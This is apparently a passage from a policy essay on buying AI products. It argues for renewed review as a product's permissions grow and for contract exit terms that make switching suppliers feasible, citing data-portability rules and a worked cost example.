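A low-risk product rarely stays low-risk. A tutor that starts with one class and no names may have 5,000 students and access to the grading system two years later, without anyone deciding to take on the extra risk. A light approval should therefore require a new review when the product passes a set number of users, handles a new kind of data or connects to a new system. AI products should also be reviewed again when they gain permission to act. For example, a tutor that only comments on drafts can mislead a student, and letting it send email adds the risk that it will leak the drafts.

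### Rules that make it easier to leave

Lower entry costs do little for Redpen if buyers can't leave their current supplier. Being able to leave also lets buyers act on bad news about a supplier. In the invented GCC High example, an agency would have had to spend $6m, including $5m on moving elsewhere, to avoid an expected loss of $3m. If better contract terms had cut the cost of moving to $1m, refusal would have cost $2m, less than the expected loss.

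Terms that make it easier to switch suppliers have to go into the contract before the buyer becomes dependent. They can require the supplier to export data in a format that a competitor can use, keep the old service running during the move, and delete its copies by a fixed date. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI, including through terms on data portability and clear pricing. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply that September, gives cloud customers a right to switch and, as passed, bans switching charges from January 2027. It is too early to know whether either measure has led many buyers to switch.

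Even with a right to export its data, a buyer that switches suppliers must train staff on the new product and wait for the new supplier to pass a review, so vetting itself helps keep the buyer locked in. An agency could approve a second supplier in advance and give it a small share of the work. This costs more in ordinary years, but it makes the agency's threat to leave its main supplier believable and gives a small supplier a first contract without making the agency depend on it.

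Exit terms have a fixed cost. Redpen would have to build an export tool, and a large supplier can spread that cost over many more customers. But newcomers get most of the benefit. Los Angeles lost its chatbot when AllHere ran out of money, partly because no other supplier could take over. A university that can move its drafts to another tutor within a month takes much less risk in buying one from a twelve-person company.
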